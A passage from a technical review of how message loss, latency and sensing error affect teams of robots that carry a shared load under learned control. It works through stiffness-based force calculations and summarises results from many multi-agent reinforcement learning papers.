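Larger teams generally hold the load flatter, and a single policy trained with two robots works with ten, which is a strong result. The drop rates are less reassuring, since the 5.5% rate with three robots amounts to a failure every two and a half minutes of simulated operation.

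These simulations included sensor noise and slow updates of the object's position, but Pandit and colleagues report none in which a robot stopped receiving commands. Training partly prepares a robot for a missing partner, because for about half of the two-robot training time, one robot's flag was set to let go and the other learned to manage alone. But a partner that freezes with its hands still pressed against the box resists the motion, unlike one that has let go.

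### What a link is worth when a robot fails

The best evidence on communication loss comes from robots that push a load. In *Deep reinforcement learning of event-triggered communication and control for multi-agent cooperative transport* (Shibata, Jimbo and Matsubara, 2021), each simulated robot's policy produces a motion command at every step and decides which partners to hear from and which data to request. The reward falls with the load's distance from its target and with every item of data requested. Researchers call this event-triggered communication because robots request data only when something makes the data worth having. The policy receives −1 in place of any item the robot does not request.

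In one task, robots fixed rigidly to a load learned to request almost nothing from each other, and moved the load about as well as robots that shared everything at every step. As with the humanoids, the team could do without robot-to-robot messages because it had another source of information. Each robot received a broadcast of the load's position, speed and target.

In the other task, one robot's motor failed partway through, at a time and place its partners could not know in advance. Over 1,000 runs, robots that shared all their data four times a second brought the load to within 20 cm of the target 99% of the time. Robots that received no data from partners, or received it only every five seconds, succeeded between 84% and 87% of the time. The event-triggered policies also reached 99%, using about a sixtieth of the data that constant sharing used. Just after the failure, one working robot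 requested the stopped robot's velocity command, then moved to a different pushing position.

So a link that carried very little data prevented most of the failures. Testing a team by dropping messages at random could therefore miss the losses that matter, because most random losses will fall in periods when the policy has requested nothing. Losing a few particular messages could bring back the failures that the link prevents. Those messages may also be more likely than average to be lost, because the electrical fault that stops an arm can also disable its transmitter.

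The comparison with arms is limited because a pushing robot can drive around a stopped partner, whereas an arm gripping a beam is still attached to the arm that stopped. In the real-robot demonstration, one computer ran all the policies using motion-capture data and sent velocity commands to the robots over Wi-Fi four times a second. Shibata and colleagues varied what the robots received from each other in simulation, but the Wi-Fi link was the most exposed one, and they don't report any test in which the velocity commands failed to arrive.

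### Policies that depend less on each other

In *Planning Not to Talk*, Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2022) asked whether a team could choose behaviour that needs fewer messages. In their example, two robots must reach targets on the far side of rough terrain without getting too close to each other. The shortest route for both goes through the same narrow valley, so they have to take turns. A second valley runs beside a lake that a robot may fall into.

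When the communication link fails, each robot uses what Karabag and colleagues call imaginary play. It simulates its partner from the last state it received, using the policy they agreed on, and acts as though the simulation were real. When the link returns, real data replace the simulation.

How well this works depends on how closely the robots' paths are tied together. Karabag and colleagues measure that with total correlation:

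C = H(X¹) + H(X²) − H(X)

Here X¹ and X² are the two robots' paths (their sequences of states and actions), X is the pair of paths, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the paths are independent, the entropy of the pair is the sum of the two separate entropies, and C is zero. If one robot's path gives information about the other's, C is positive.

This leads to a guarantee. Let v be the probability that both robots reach their targets safely with a working link. If the link fails, even at a moment that depends on what the robots have been doing, the probability is still at least

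v − √(1 − e^(−C))

If the link instead fails at random in a fraction q of time steps, qC replaces C. The guarantee weakens quickly as dependence grows. With v = 0.97, the guaranteed minimum is 0.87 for C = 0.01, 0.66 for C = 0.1, and 0.17 for C = 1. Actual performance may be much better than these minimums.

Karabag and colleagues then used a planner to search for policies with a high chance of success, short paths and a low total correlation, which they call minimum-dependency policies. The ordinary policy sent both robots through the shared valley and succeeded with probability 0.99 with the link and 0.82 without it. The minimum-dependency policy sent the robots through separate valleys and succeeded with probability 0.97 with or without the link. When the link failed at random, the ordinary policy also did well until the link failed in more than about 40% of time steps.

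It is less clear how much the method reduced the dependence itself, because Karabag and colleagues report in one place that total correlation fell to about a fifth of the ordinary policy's value and in another that it fell by three orders of magnitude.

The guarantee does not apply to two arms holding a beam, because its proof assumes that each robot's next state depends only on its own state and action, and arms that share a beam move each other. The planner also needs a complete model of the task, and even two robots on a small grid required an optimisation with 15,625 variables. Imaginary play is also weak for shared loads because the simulated partner always follows the policy. The prediction is therefore wrong if the real partner has stalled, which is when an accurate prediction matters most.

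### Tests that drop messages

*AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) proposes a standard set of communication faults for testing cooperating robots. In its navigation task, a coordinator sends four agents their destinations on a 20-by-20 grid. The agents reach 96.7% of the destinations with a perfect link, but only 10.0% when the link loses 80% of messages at random. Sending each message twice raises this to 21.9%, because the chance of losing both copies is 64% (0.8 × 0.8), compared with 80% for a single copy.

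Sending each message twice helps less when losses come in bursts. At an average loss of 40%, duplicates raised the share of destinations reached from 55.0% to 86.1% when losses were independent, but only from 58.3% to 68.3% when they came in bursts, because a burst tends to drop both copies. Duplicates also take up twice the capacity. When Bansal and Gangwani cut each message in half to make room for its copy, the agents reached 34.2% of their destinations even with no losses, because many messages no longer contained the destination.

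We should not read these percentages as forecasts for robot arms. A loss rate of 80% is far above the 5% to 30% that Bansal and Gangwani give for wireless links between robots. The agents follow hand-coded rules in a grid world with no masses or forces, and an agent that never receives its destination wanders at random. Bansal and Gangwani measure robustness as the share of performance lost to a fault, so a team that never communicates scores as perfectly robust, even though it reaches 3.6% of its destinations in the navigation task. They call this robustness trivial and recommend also reporting performance on a perfect link. AEN-TD3 would also get a perfect score for message loss, although its left arm might keep lifting while its partner is stalled.

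Learned policies have worked despite heavy communication loss when the robots share only a workspace. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), four simulated agents reached their goals without collisions when communication was off for 75% of an episode. When it was off 95% of the time, only one of the four finished in the paper's example.

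*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) tested teams of 20 to 100 robots at loss rates of 20%, 40% and 60%. The policies were trained at the same loss rates, so the results cannot show how a policy performs when loss is worse than its designers expected. The study also recorded how often a safety filter outside the policy changed a robot's command. Tests on robot arms should record this too, since a policy may keep its success rate under loss only because the filter changes more of its commands.

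The harm from a lost message also depends on how the robots hold a shared load. *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, So and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy trained for drones that carry one load on cables. In simulation, each drone uses its own sensors and communicates with drones within 25 cm.

Each simulated cable acts like a spring with a stiffness of at most 0.3 N/m, so if a lost message led to a position error of 5 cm, the pull would change by no more than 0.015 N. For the soft pair of arms, the same error would produce a force of 75 N. Poor coordination matters less with cables than with a firm grip, so a drone team that tolerated lost messages would be weak evidence that arms could do the same.

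No published test appears to drop messages between arms that hold one object under learned control. The central policy of Luo and colleagues would be a good first test case because it needs the joint angles of both arms. A tester could freeze one arm's six joint-angle readings for a single step of 250 ms, then for two seconds, then for the rest of the lift, while sensors record the force at both grippers. The tester should also repeat each test with that arm stalled, since a failing arm may well be why its messages have stopped.

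## Latency

Latency is the time between a measurement or command and its effect. The arms keep moving during this time, so a late message can do as much harm as one that never arrives. At 0.25 m/s, an arm travels 25 mm in a tenth of a second.

### Where the time goes

Every stage between an event and the robots' response adds delay. The table lists assumed delays for a team in which a camera tracks the load and a separate computer runs the policy.

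| Kind of delay | What takes the time | Shortest (ms) | Longest (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Capturing an image and finding the load in it | 20 | 50 |
| Network, inbound | Carrying the reading to the policy | 5 | 40 |
| Computing | Running the policy | 5 | 10 |
| Network, outbound | Carrying the command to the arm | 5 | 40 |
| Actuator | Building up torque until the joint moves as commanded | 20 | 20 |
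| Total | | 55 | 160 |

The delays add up because each stage starts when the previous one ends. The total varies by 105 ms here, and this variation is called jitter. A slow policy also adds waiting time, up to 250 ms in the UR5e lift.

Clock offset is the difference between two computers' clocks. It can hide a delay or create one. Suppose the right arm's clock is 40 ms ahead of the left arm's. A reading that takes 50 ms to travel from right to left then appears to be only 10 ms old. If a planner tells both arms to start at the same clock time, the right arm starts 40 ms early.

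### Stale values look valid

A watchdog timer can detect missing messages but not late ones that keep arriving regularly. Suppose a congested network delays every message by 300 ms. The left arm still receives 20 messages a second, all with plausible joint angles, so the timer never runs out. If the right arm stalls, the left arm keeps receiving readings from before the stall for another 300 ms, during which it moves 75 mm at 0.25 m/s.

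Each message therefore needs a time stamp, and each receiver needs an age limit beyond which it treats a value as missing. *Multi-agent Policy Gradient Algorithms for Cyber-physical Systems with Lossy Communication* (Redder, Ramaswamy and Karl, 2022) uses the term "age of information" for how old the newest available data are. The paper applies this measure to agents that exchange data while learning, but the measure is just as useful while robots are working, because the age rises both when a message is late and when one is lost and the receiver has to keep using the previous value.

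The check works only if the arms' clocks are synchronised. Otherwise, an arm can measure only the round-trip delay to its partner, and a 100 ms round trip could be 50 ms each way, or 10 ms one way and 90 ms the other.

### Equal and unequal delay

Suppose a planner sends two arms the same moving reference for a beam that they carry lengthwise at 0.25 m/s. Each gripper trails the reference by its speed times its delay. If both arms have a 120 ms delay, both grippers trail by 30 mm, so the distance between them stays correct and the beam arrives 120 ms late.

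Now suppose the left arm's delay is 20 ms and the right arm's is 120 ms. The left gripper trails by 5 mm and the right by 30 mm, so the spacing is wrong by

δ = v(τ₂ − τ₁) = 0.25 m/s × (0.120 s − 0.020 s) = 25 mm

By the stiffness rule, that means a force of 37.5 N for the soft pair of arms and 500 N for the stiff pair, if nothing slips or breaks first. The arms squeeze the beam when the slower arm is in front and stretch it on the return trip, when the slower arm is behind. Jitter changes the difference between the delays, so the force also fluctuates.

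Engineers can remove most of this error by making the faster arm wait. Each arm holds its command until a common deadline, as Yang and Liew's wheeled robots do. If both arms are delayed by 120 ms, the only remaining mismatch comes from clock offset, and a 10 ms offset causes a 2.5 mm error. But the whole team then responds as slowly as its slowest member. After a stop command, it moves 30 mm before it starts braking, which adds to the distance it must keep from people.

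### When equal delay is dangerous

A delay that is the same for every arm is harmless in this example because the reference doesn't depend on the forces the arms measure. When those forces affect the motion, an equal delay can make the team unstable.

Suppose two arms push a panel against a rigid wall and aim for a total force F*. A controller reads the actual force F and moves both arms towards the wall at speed g(F* − F), where g is a gain that the engineer chooses. The force changes at a rate equal to the arms' combined stiffness k times their speed. If the delay around the loop is τ, then

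dF/dt = kg[F* − F(t − τ)]

Without a delay, the force rises smoothly to F*. With a delay, the controller is still using a lower reading when the force reaches F*, so the arms keep pushing. By the time the reading catches up, the force is too high. The arms then back off, and for the same reason they back off too far. These swings die out if kgτ is less than π/2 (about 1.57) and grow if it is more.

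With a gain g of 1 mm/s per newton, the delay each pair of arms can tolerate depends on its stiffness. The soft arms have a combined stiffness k of 6,000 N/m when they push the same way, so the product kg is 6 per second and the limit is about 260 ms. For the stiff arms, k is 80,000 N/m and the limit is just under 20 ms. With a 120 ms delay, the soft pair overshoots and then settles, but the stiff pair hits the wall harder with each swing until something limits the motion. The two arms move together throughout, so a monitor that measures only internal force would not detect the problem.

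This loop leaves out mass and damping, so its limits are approximate. Reducing the gain would stabilize the stiff pair, but the arms would retreat more slowly from excessive force.

Engineers have studied this problem in teleoperation, where a remote follower arm copies a leader that a person moves. Passivity-based controllers prevent the communication link from adding energy to the system and can guarantee stability for a constant delay of any length. However, Deng and Yang point out in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026) that this guarantee does not extend to random, varying delays. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Gain Tuning in Control of Teleoperation Manipulators* (2026) describes an earlier scheme that guarantees stability when delays vary within a bound. Engineers who rely on such a guarantee need to establish the longest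 possible delay, not just the average.

Some controllers tolerate very long delays. *Distributed Motion Control of Multiple Mobile Manipulators for Reducing Interaction Wrench* (2024) tested a non-learned controller for several wheeled robots with arms that handle one object together. With random communication delays of up to 5 seconds, the team took 7.84 seconds to settle. Over 100 repetitions at each setting, longer delays slowed settling but had little effect on the final error. This result is more reassuring for a long, steady carry than for starts, turns and stops, because the robots' motions don't match while the team is settling.

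### What a late observation leaves out

Reinforcement learning usually assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state and action are enough to predict what happens next. A late observation breaks this assumption, because the arm has already acted on commands whose effects the observation doesn't show. For example, a policy that receives an old reading of a tilted beam may correct the same tilt twice.

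The standard repair is to add to the policy's input the actions that the robot has taken since the observation. For a delay of k steps, the input becomes

x̃ₜ = (sₜ₋ₖ, aₜ₋ₖ, …, aₜ₋₁)

where s is the last state received and each a is an action. For a single robot with a constant delay, this restores the Markov property, because the old state and the later actions contain everything needed to predict the present one.

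The policy's input grows with the delay because it includes the past actions that cover the delay. For an arm with six joint angles and six joint commands, running at 100 steps a second, a 120 ms delay adds 12 past actions and increases the input from 6 numbers to 78. The number of possible action sequences grows much faster. With four possible moves at each step, there are 64 sequences for a delay of three steps and more than 16 million for a delay of twelve.

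In *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026) extend this theory to teams. They prove that constant observation and action delays are interchangeable and can be added together, as long as each policy receives its full history of observations and actions, which soon becomes too long to use. For constant delays, their proof contradicts the argument by Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Delay Compensation*, that this equivalence could not hold for teams because each agent's delayed actions affect the others.

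The shorter input x̃ is enough only if each robot's motion is independent of the others' actions. Two arms holding a beam don't meet this condition. Suppose the left arm has raised its end for three steps since the last reading. The beam is level if the right arm did the same and tilted if the right arm stalled, but the left arm's input is identical in both cases. Adding the right arm's actions to the input would help, but they have to arrive as messages, which may also be late.

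Sintes and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a small grid, where two agents had to pass through one gap in a wall and one of them had a delay of three steps. Learning went equally well with late observations and late actions when the agents could pass through each other, but when they could block each other, late observations made learning noisier and the results worse.

Late actions cause two further problems. First, during training, the reward at each step results from an action chosen k steps earlier, but an ordinary update attributes it to the newest action. Sintes and colleagues corrected this by storing each decision until it took effect. Second, at the start of a task, the robot stands still until its first command takes effect. On an open grid, the delayed agent lost three steps this way. In a two-arm lift, the delayed robot's partner would begin lifting alone.

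The closest test to a shared load used Multiwalker, a simulated task in which two-legged robots carry a package on top of them. Sintes and colleagues trained pairs of walkers with delayed observations, using the shorter input, and then tested them with delayed actions over 300 episodes per delay. The switch reduced performance only slightly, but performance fell as the delay grew. The package rests on the walkers, so the test provides little evidence about the force between two grippers.

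### Training with delay and estimating the present

The simplest remedy is to randomise the delay during training (domain randomisation). Fu and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks in a simulated game of tag, where three pursuers chase a faster target. In each observation, the information about every other agent or object could be delayed by a different random amount. The table gives average scores over 1,280 episodes per setting, where higher is better.

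| Policy | No delay | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without delay | 213.4 | 84.5 | 66.1 |
| Trained with random delays | 110.2 | 125.4 | 101.5 |
| Trained with random delays and the full compensation method | 209.8 | 182.9 | 160.5 |

Training with random delays made the policy more robust, but roughly halved its score when there was no delay. Robot arms trained this way might be slow or clumsy on a good network.

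The compensation method avoids most of that loss by estimating what the agent would observe without a delay. A neural network receives the late observation, earlier observations and actions, and information about how late each part is. One version, Echo, advances the estimate one step at a time, while another, Flash, calculates it in a single step. The full method also gives the critic undelayed data during training and uses a teacher policy trained with short delays. The estimate seems to provide most of the benefit. With a six-step delay, only giving the critic undelayed data raised the score from 125.4 to 142.3, and adding Echo raised it to 173.8.

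These results come from games with no arms or shared load, and two features of the method may cause problems when two arms carry a beam. Fu and colleagues assume that the information received about each agent or object describes only that agent or object, but the position of a beam depends on both arms. Computing the estimate also takes about 20 ms for Echo and 4 ms for Flash with a six-step delay. If only one arm ran Echo, the extra 20 ms would cause a spacing error of 5 mm when the arms move at 0.25 m/s.

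### Learning how long to wait

An agent can wait for a late message instead of estimating it. *DACOM* (Yuan, Chung and colleagues, 2023) lets each agent learn how long to wait. A network called TimeNet sets a time limit based on the agent's own observation and the recent state of the communication links. Training balances the benefit of receiving more messages against the disadvantage of acting later.

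Yuan and colleagues tested their method, DACOM, in a pursuit game with average delays from 10% to 90% of the time between steps. DACOM did better than the other methods over most of this range, but above 70% it did no better than agents that never communicated. They report no advantage over existing methods when delays are below 10%. They also tested DACOM on simulated traffic and battles in the video game StarCraft II, but not on robot arms or shared loads.

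With learned waiting, arms that share a load may act at different moments if each sets its own time limit. These tests could not reveal that problem. If one arm waits 10 ms and the other 60 ms, their spacing will be off by 12.5 mm at 0.25 m/s. A learned limit would be safer if it set one deadline for the whole team.

### A learned correction on a real arm

Deng and Yang tested a learned method on a real robot arm with random delays. Their follower arm copies a leader's motion using a conventional controller, a recurrent network that estimates the leader's current position, and a residual policy, which learns to correct the controller's remaining errors by making small adjustments to the torques.

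The estimator is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which carries information from one input to the next. It receives the leader's recent joint positions and speeds, and the delay, then predicts the leader's motion in 4 ms steps up to the present. When a new measurement arrives, it discards its earlier predictions and restarts from that measurement. This gives the controller a smooth signal between messages.

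In simulation, Deng and Yang compared this method with PMDC, an earlier learned method, and with a conventional controller that used the late data directly. The delay varied randomly within each range. The table gives the average distance between the two grippers' positions.

| Total delay (ms) | Conventional controller (mm) | PMDC (mm) | LSTM and residual policy (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–210 | 240 | 99 | 36 |
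| 250–290 | 618 | 119 | 50 |
| 90–290 | 671 | 100 | 37 |

The narrow latency range of 170–210 ms and the wide range of 90–290 ms have the same midpoint, so comparing them shows the effect of jitter. Higher jitter nearly tripled the conventional controller's error but barely changed the error of either learned method. Deng and Yang write that PMDC degrades significantly under high jitter, but their figures show that its error increased by only 1 mm.

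The conventional controller's largest error was 1.4 m, although the leader's path was only about 0.4 m across in each horizontal direction. If the follower had simply lagged behind the leader, its error could not have been that large, so the delay must have made the controller unstable, even without contact.

On the real arm, with delays of 90–290 ms, the new method had an average error of 45 mm and a maximum of 78 mm. Deng and Yang did not retrain it for the real robot, so these results are good evidence that the method transfers from simulation. However, they tested the other two methods only in simulation and did not test the estimator without the residual policy, so it is unclear how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

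The experiment used one follower arm tracing a path in free space. An average error of 45 mm might be acceptable there, but the same error in the spacing of two grippers would put 67.5 N on a beam held by the soft pair. The training and test paths were also smooth and repetitive, so they were easier to predict than a sudden stop. Like imaginary play, the estimator will not detect a partner's stall until a measurement of it arrives.

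### Coordinating through the load

Robots can avoid message delay if each one responds to the forces that its partners apply to the load. *Cooperative Grasping and Transportation using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Ternary Force Representation* (Bernard-Tiong, Tsurumine and colleagues, 2024) trained robots to grasp and carry an object this way. Changes in grip force or in the object's size and shape can distort the force signal, so the policies received a simplified, three-valued version of it. The method tolerated these changes in simulation and on real robots.

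This approach involves both contact and several robots, and it removes the network delay between the robots. But force sensors, computers and motors still take time to respond, so a stiff team that reacts strongly to measured force could become unstable.

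## Sensing error

Sensing error is the difference between the true state and a robot's sensor readings, and it can occur even when the readings arrive on time. Its effect on a shared load depends on how the error changes over time and whether it is the same for every arm.

| Kind of error | Example | Does averaging several readings help? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The measured position of a still object jumps by a few millimetres from image to image | Yes, but the average lags behind a moving object |
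| Fixed offset | Someone knocks a camera, and every position is now 2 cm too far left | No |
| Drift | A force sensor's zero point creeps as the sensor warms up | No, because the average creeps too |
| Occlusion | An arm, or the load itself, blocks the camera's view | No, because there is nothing to average |
| False detection | Tracking software mistakes another object's marker for the load's | Rarely, and one wild reading can spoil the average |

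Averaging 25 independent position readings reduces noise from 5 mm to 1 mm. However, at 30 images a second, those readings are 0.4 seconds old on average, so a load moving at 0.1 m/s is 40 mm ahead of its averaged position.

When tracking software fails to detect the load, it can mark the reading as missing, and the controller can then use the same substitutes it uses for a lost message. A false detection is more dangerous because it looks like a normal reading.

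### Errors that move the load and errors that squeeze it

Suppose two equally stiff arms carry a beam, and each works out its gripper position from its own estimate of where the beam is. Along the beam, the errors in the two estimates are

ε₁ = c + e₁ and ε₂ = c + e₂

where c is the error they share and e₁ and e₂ are each arm's own. The beam ends up out of place by the average, c + (e₁ + e₂)/2. The gripper spacing is wrong by the difference, e₁ − e₂, which does not contain c.

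If both arms use a camera that is off by 20 mm, they carry the beam 20 mm too far and put no extra force on it. If only the right arm's estimate is off by 20 mm, the beam is 10 mm out of place and the spacing is wrong by 20 mm. By the stiffness rule, this spacing error produces a force of 30 N for the soft pair of arms and 400 N for the stiff pair.

Noise works the same way. If each arm has its own camera with a standard deviation of 5 mm, and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of

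√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 mm

If the arms had time to follow such an error, it would produce a force of about 11 N for the soft pair and 140 N for the stiff pair. More generally, if the two errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their difference is 5√(2(1 − ρ)) mm. It falls to 2.2 mm at ρ = 0.9 and to zero when the errors are identical.

Arms that share a single camera can still have different errors, because each arm converts the camera's measurements into its own coordinates using a separate calibration of where the camera is relative to its base. If the right arm's calibration is off by 3 mm, the stiff pair squeezes or stretches the beam with 60 N of force throughout the carry.

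### Three arms and one camera

In *Scalable Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Collective Influence Estimation*, camera errors caused problems when three real robot arms lifted a disk together. The UR5e arms stand 120 degrees apart and raise the disk by its ring-shaped handle, from 0.896 m to 1.36 m in simulation. The method, CIEN-SAC, adds a collective influence estimation network (CIEN) to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm that encourages varied actions. The network uses the disk's height and tilt to estimate the other arms' combined influence as two numbers. This estimate stays the same size as arms are added, whereas estimating the partners' joint commands separately would take six numbers here and three more for each additional arm.

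The influence estimate adds no new measurement, but it appears to help training. With it, nine of ten runs learned the lift within 40,000 episodes, and the tenth reached only about 1.3 m. Separate policies given the disk's state but not the estimate learned much worse, while a central policy succeeded in all ten runs.

The simulator supplies the disk's exact height and tilt. On the real robots, one camera tracked printed markers on the disk, with errors of 1 cm in height and 1 degree in tilt. If two grippers are half a metre apart, a 1-degree tilt means a height difference of about 9 mm. The camera's errors led to much larger errors in the policy's commands, and the grippers repeatedly squeezed the disk. In CIEN-SAC, a camera error reaches the policy both directly and through the influence estimate.

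The beam calculation implies that an error shared by all the arms should move the disk without squeezing it, provided every arm aims for a matching point on the same object. A neural network won't necessarily respond to a wrong height with joint commands that fit together, and CIEN-SAC uses three separately trained networks. The policies may also have used camera readings from different moments. The researchers don't report testing either explanation.

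To repair the policies, the researchers trained one successful central policy and one set of CIEN-SAC policies for another 8,000 episodes each, with noise in the observations. Because the noise made learning harder, they lowered the target from 1.36 m to 1.25 m. CIEN-SAC earned the higher reward after about 4,000 of these episodes. The researchers attribute this to the independent noise each arm received, which exposed the arms to more varied situations. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only one central policy and one CIEN-SAC set. As with the block-assembly arms, training with random noise also does little to prepare the arms for a fixed offset.

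On hardware, both retrained controllers then lifted the disk in about 12 seconds with no noticeable squeezing or damage. The paper gives height and tilt curves but not the number of lifts or the gripper forces. The trial shows that each controller can complete the lower lift, but not how often it succeeds. It is also weak evidence that the squeezing stopped, because a 2 mm mismatch would be hard to see but would put 40 N on the load if the arms were as stiff as the stiff pair. The central policy also succeeded, so the trial doesn't show that CIEN-SAC handles camera error better.

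### Losing sight of the load

Pandit and colleagues test the effect of missing information more directly, using four-legged robots that carry a load by pressing pads against it. Their method is called decentralised pinch-lift-move (decPLM). The continuous version updates the position and orientation of each robot's contact point 50 times a second. The start-only version provides this information only at the start, after which the robot relies on its own joint and body sensors. Training the start-only version directly was difficult, so the researchers reduced the updates in stages, from 50 a second to 25, 5, 0.25 and finally none.

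The reward helps make up for the missing information. It compares points on the robot's pad and body with target points that move with the load, and falls as the average squared distance between them grows. This teaches each robot to move as though it were bolted to the load. With five robots, the version that received information only at the start and trained with this reward followed speed commands about 50% better than a version with continuous information but without this reward.

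That result was for a 2 kg box. The table shows how the two versions performed with other loads. Both were trained with the special reward on boxes of up to 2 kg. Each figure comes from 500 simulated 14-second episodes, with noise in all observations.

| Load | Robots | Dropped or not lifted, continuous (%) | Dropped or not lifted, start only (%) | Height error, continuous (cm) | Height error, start only (cm) |
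|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log, 2 kg | 2 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| Barrel, 3 kg | 3 | 0.1 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 8.0 |
| Couch, 10 kg | 5 | 15.0 | 51.5 | 9.8 | 18.7 |

Continuous information prevented many drops, although the start-only robots followed speed commands better with the barrel. Weight, shape and team size all change from row to row, so we can't tell from the table which of them made the information more valuable. Weight alone does matter, because the start-only robots had a much higher drop rate with a 15 kg box. With that box, robots also fell or collided in 5% of episodes with continuous information and 40% without it.

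Larger teams did better with the 2 kg box. Going from two robots to ten cut the speed error from 0.1 to 0.02 m/s and the drop rate from 5% to less than 1%, although each robot in the larger team also carried less weight. Extra robots also generally helped the start-only version carry heavier boxes, but even large teams struggled beyond about 15 kg.

The hardware demonstrations used the start-only version with teams of two, three and four robots. The joint sensors had offsets that the researchers had to correct by external calibration, and the boxes deformed, which disrupted the contact cues. These problems are particularly serious for a start-only policy because, after the start, it relies only on joint readings and contact. Pandit and colleagues don't report how many trials succeeded.

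A policy with memory can tolerate short gaps in its sensor data. *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) replaced one agent's audio signal with zeros in a random half of the time steps. With a model that carries forward an estimate of the state and corrects it when the signal returns, the success rate fell only from 91.4% to 85.2%. A simpler model had a success rate of 30.9%. Random gaps are usually short, so this is weak evidence that a policy could cope with an arm blocking a camera for ten seconds.

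### Inferring what the robots are holding

Robots may also need to know properties of a load that no sensor measures directly. The wheeled robots of Shibata and colleagues must handle objects of unknown mass, friction and shape. Their method, DeReCo, uses each robot's partial information about the object, namely the object's position relative to the gripper and touch signals from the fingers. It does not use camera images to work out the shape.

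In the first phase of training, the policy receives the true mass, friction and shape, which one layer of the network compresses into a short code. In the second phase, the researchers record this code alongside each robot's ordinary observations and train a second network with a memory to reproduce the code from the observations alone. They then retrain the policy using the estimated code.

In simulation, DeReCo succeeded in 91% of trials with familiar shapes and 80% with unfamiliar ones, compared with 82% and 68% for a policy trained with the same critic but no such estimate. Shibata and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the code captures anything about shape, rather than only mass and friction, so the higher success rates don't establish that DeReCo infers shape. All the objects also had the same arrangement of grasping points.

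The same experiments show the effect of a false detection. One comparison policy received the object's true properties, including a label for its shape, and succeeded in 91% of trials with familiar shapes. The unfamiliar shapes had no labels, so the researchers supplied random ones, and success fell to 45%. A policy that never received any of this information succeeded in 58%. A wrong label was apparently worse than none, so software that identifies loads should be able to return "unknown", and training should include that answer.

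DeReCo's touch signals show only whether the force rose, fell or stayed about the same since the last step. A fixed offset cancels out when the software subtracts one reading from the next. But a squeeze that builds slowly enough could register as "no change" at every step.

The real lifts did little to test sensing error because they relied on motion capture. The final distance from the target averaged 9 cm, just under the 10 cm limit, so a camera offset of 2 cm in the wrong direction could have turned many of the successes into failures.

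### The theory of false observations

The best policy is not obvious when observations may be false. In *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, Han, Su and colleagues (2022) assume that each agent has an opponent who can replace the true state with a false one from a permitted set, such as all positions within 1 cm of the truth. The agents act on the false states, but the object moves according to the true one. Single-robot theory doesn't cover this case, because each agent may receive a different false state.

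Let V(s) be the total future reward that a team policy π can expect from state s when the opponents follow a rule χ. The policy's worst-case value is then

V̄(s) = min over χ of V(s)

Han and colleagues prove that there may be no policy with the highest worst-case value in every state. Suppose a load should stop at 1.25 m, and the camera may report 1.24 m when the load is at either 1.23 m or 1.25 m. The policy should lift in the first case but not the second, yet it can receive the same reading in both. Whichever response it favours, another policy does better in one of the two states.

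A Nash equilibrium may not exist either. *RoMFAC* (2022) contains a similar proof. Han and colleagues therefore propose maximising the average worst-case value over the possible starting states, and prove that a policy can always achieve this maximum if there are finitely many states and actions. Joint angles vary continuously, so the proof does not directly cover robot arms. The average can also be high even if the worst case from a rare starting state is very bad, which matters more for safety than for ordinary performance.

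If the false readings follow a fixed probability distribution, as ordinary noise does, the problem is the usual one of acting on incomplete information and doesn't require this theory.

### Corrupting one agent's input

False readings for one agent can make a whole team fail. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues showed this in the video game StarCraft II in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They trained a network to find which actions by one agent would hurt its team most, then calculated small changes to that agent's input that would make it take those actions. The input had 96 numbers between −1 and 1, and the changes added up to 8.3 on average. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%.

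Lin and colleagues used the policy's internal parameters to choose these errors to do as much harm as possible. Random sensor noise is unlikely to be as damaging, so the result is a worst case, not an estimate of how often sensors will cause failures.

Errors that make agents disagree can do more harm than random errors. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) added a different pattern of errors to each agent's input, without reading the inputs or the policies. In grid-world foraging and warehouse tasks, these patterns consistently did more harm than random noise within the same limit. In foraging, performance fell fastest when all the agents had to act on the same item at once. Arms that share a load also have to act together, but the foraging and warehouse tasks involve no forces.

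Testing a policy with sensor noise on every arm is a poor substitute for testing it with a sensor fault on one arm. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments on simulated tasks that included manipulation with robotic hands. They applied either small errors to all agents or errors twice as large to one agent. Policies that coped well with one did not reliably cope with the other, though the statistical evidence for this difference is modest. *SIGMA* (2026) adds that similar errors can have different effects depending on which agent receives them. Testers should therefore corrupt each arm's readings in turn, then all of them together.

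Li and colleagues also measured recovery by starting new episodes from the states that the errors had caused, with no further sensor errors. Some policies tolerated continuing errors but recovered badly, and others did the reverse. For two arms holding a beam, recovery would mean releasing the squeezing force that built up while the camera was giving wrong readings. A test that ends when the camera starts working again would miss a failure to release it.

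### One camera or one per arm

Sharing a camera keeps the arms' estimates consistent, but a camera fault then affects every arm, which makes it a common-cause failure. The motion capture that guides the humanoids in decMHT carries the same risk. If someone knocks the camera, every arm uses the same wrong position. The error adds no force at the grips and doesn't show up when the arms' estimates are compared, but the load may be 2 cm closer to a person than the controllers assume.

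If each arm has its own camera, a fault in one camera affects one arm, and comparing the cameras' readings can reveal it. Identifying the faulty camera by majority vote takes at least three cameras, because a comparison of two shows only that one of them is wrong. However, the readings always differ slightly, even when no camera is faulty, and the load bears the force that results when the arms act on them.

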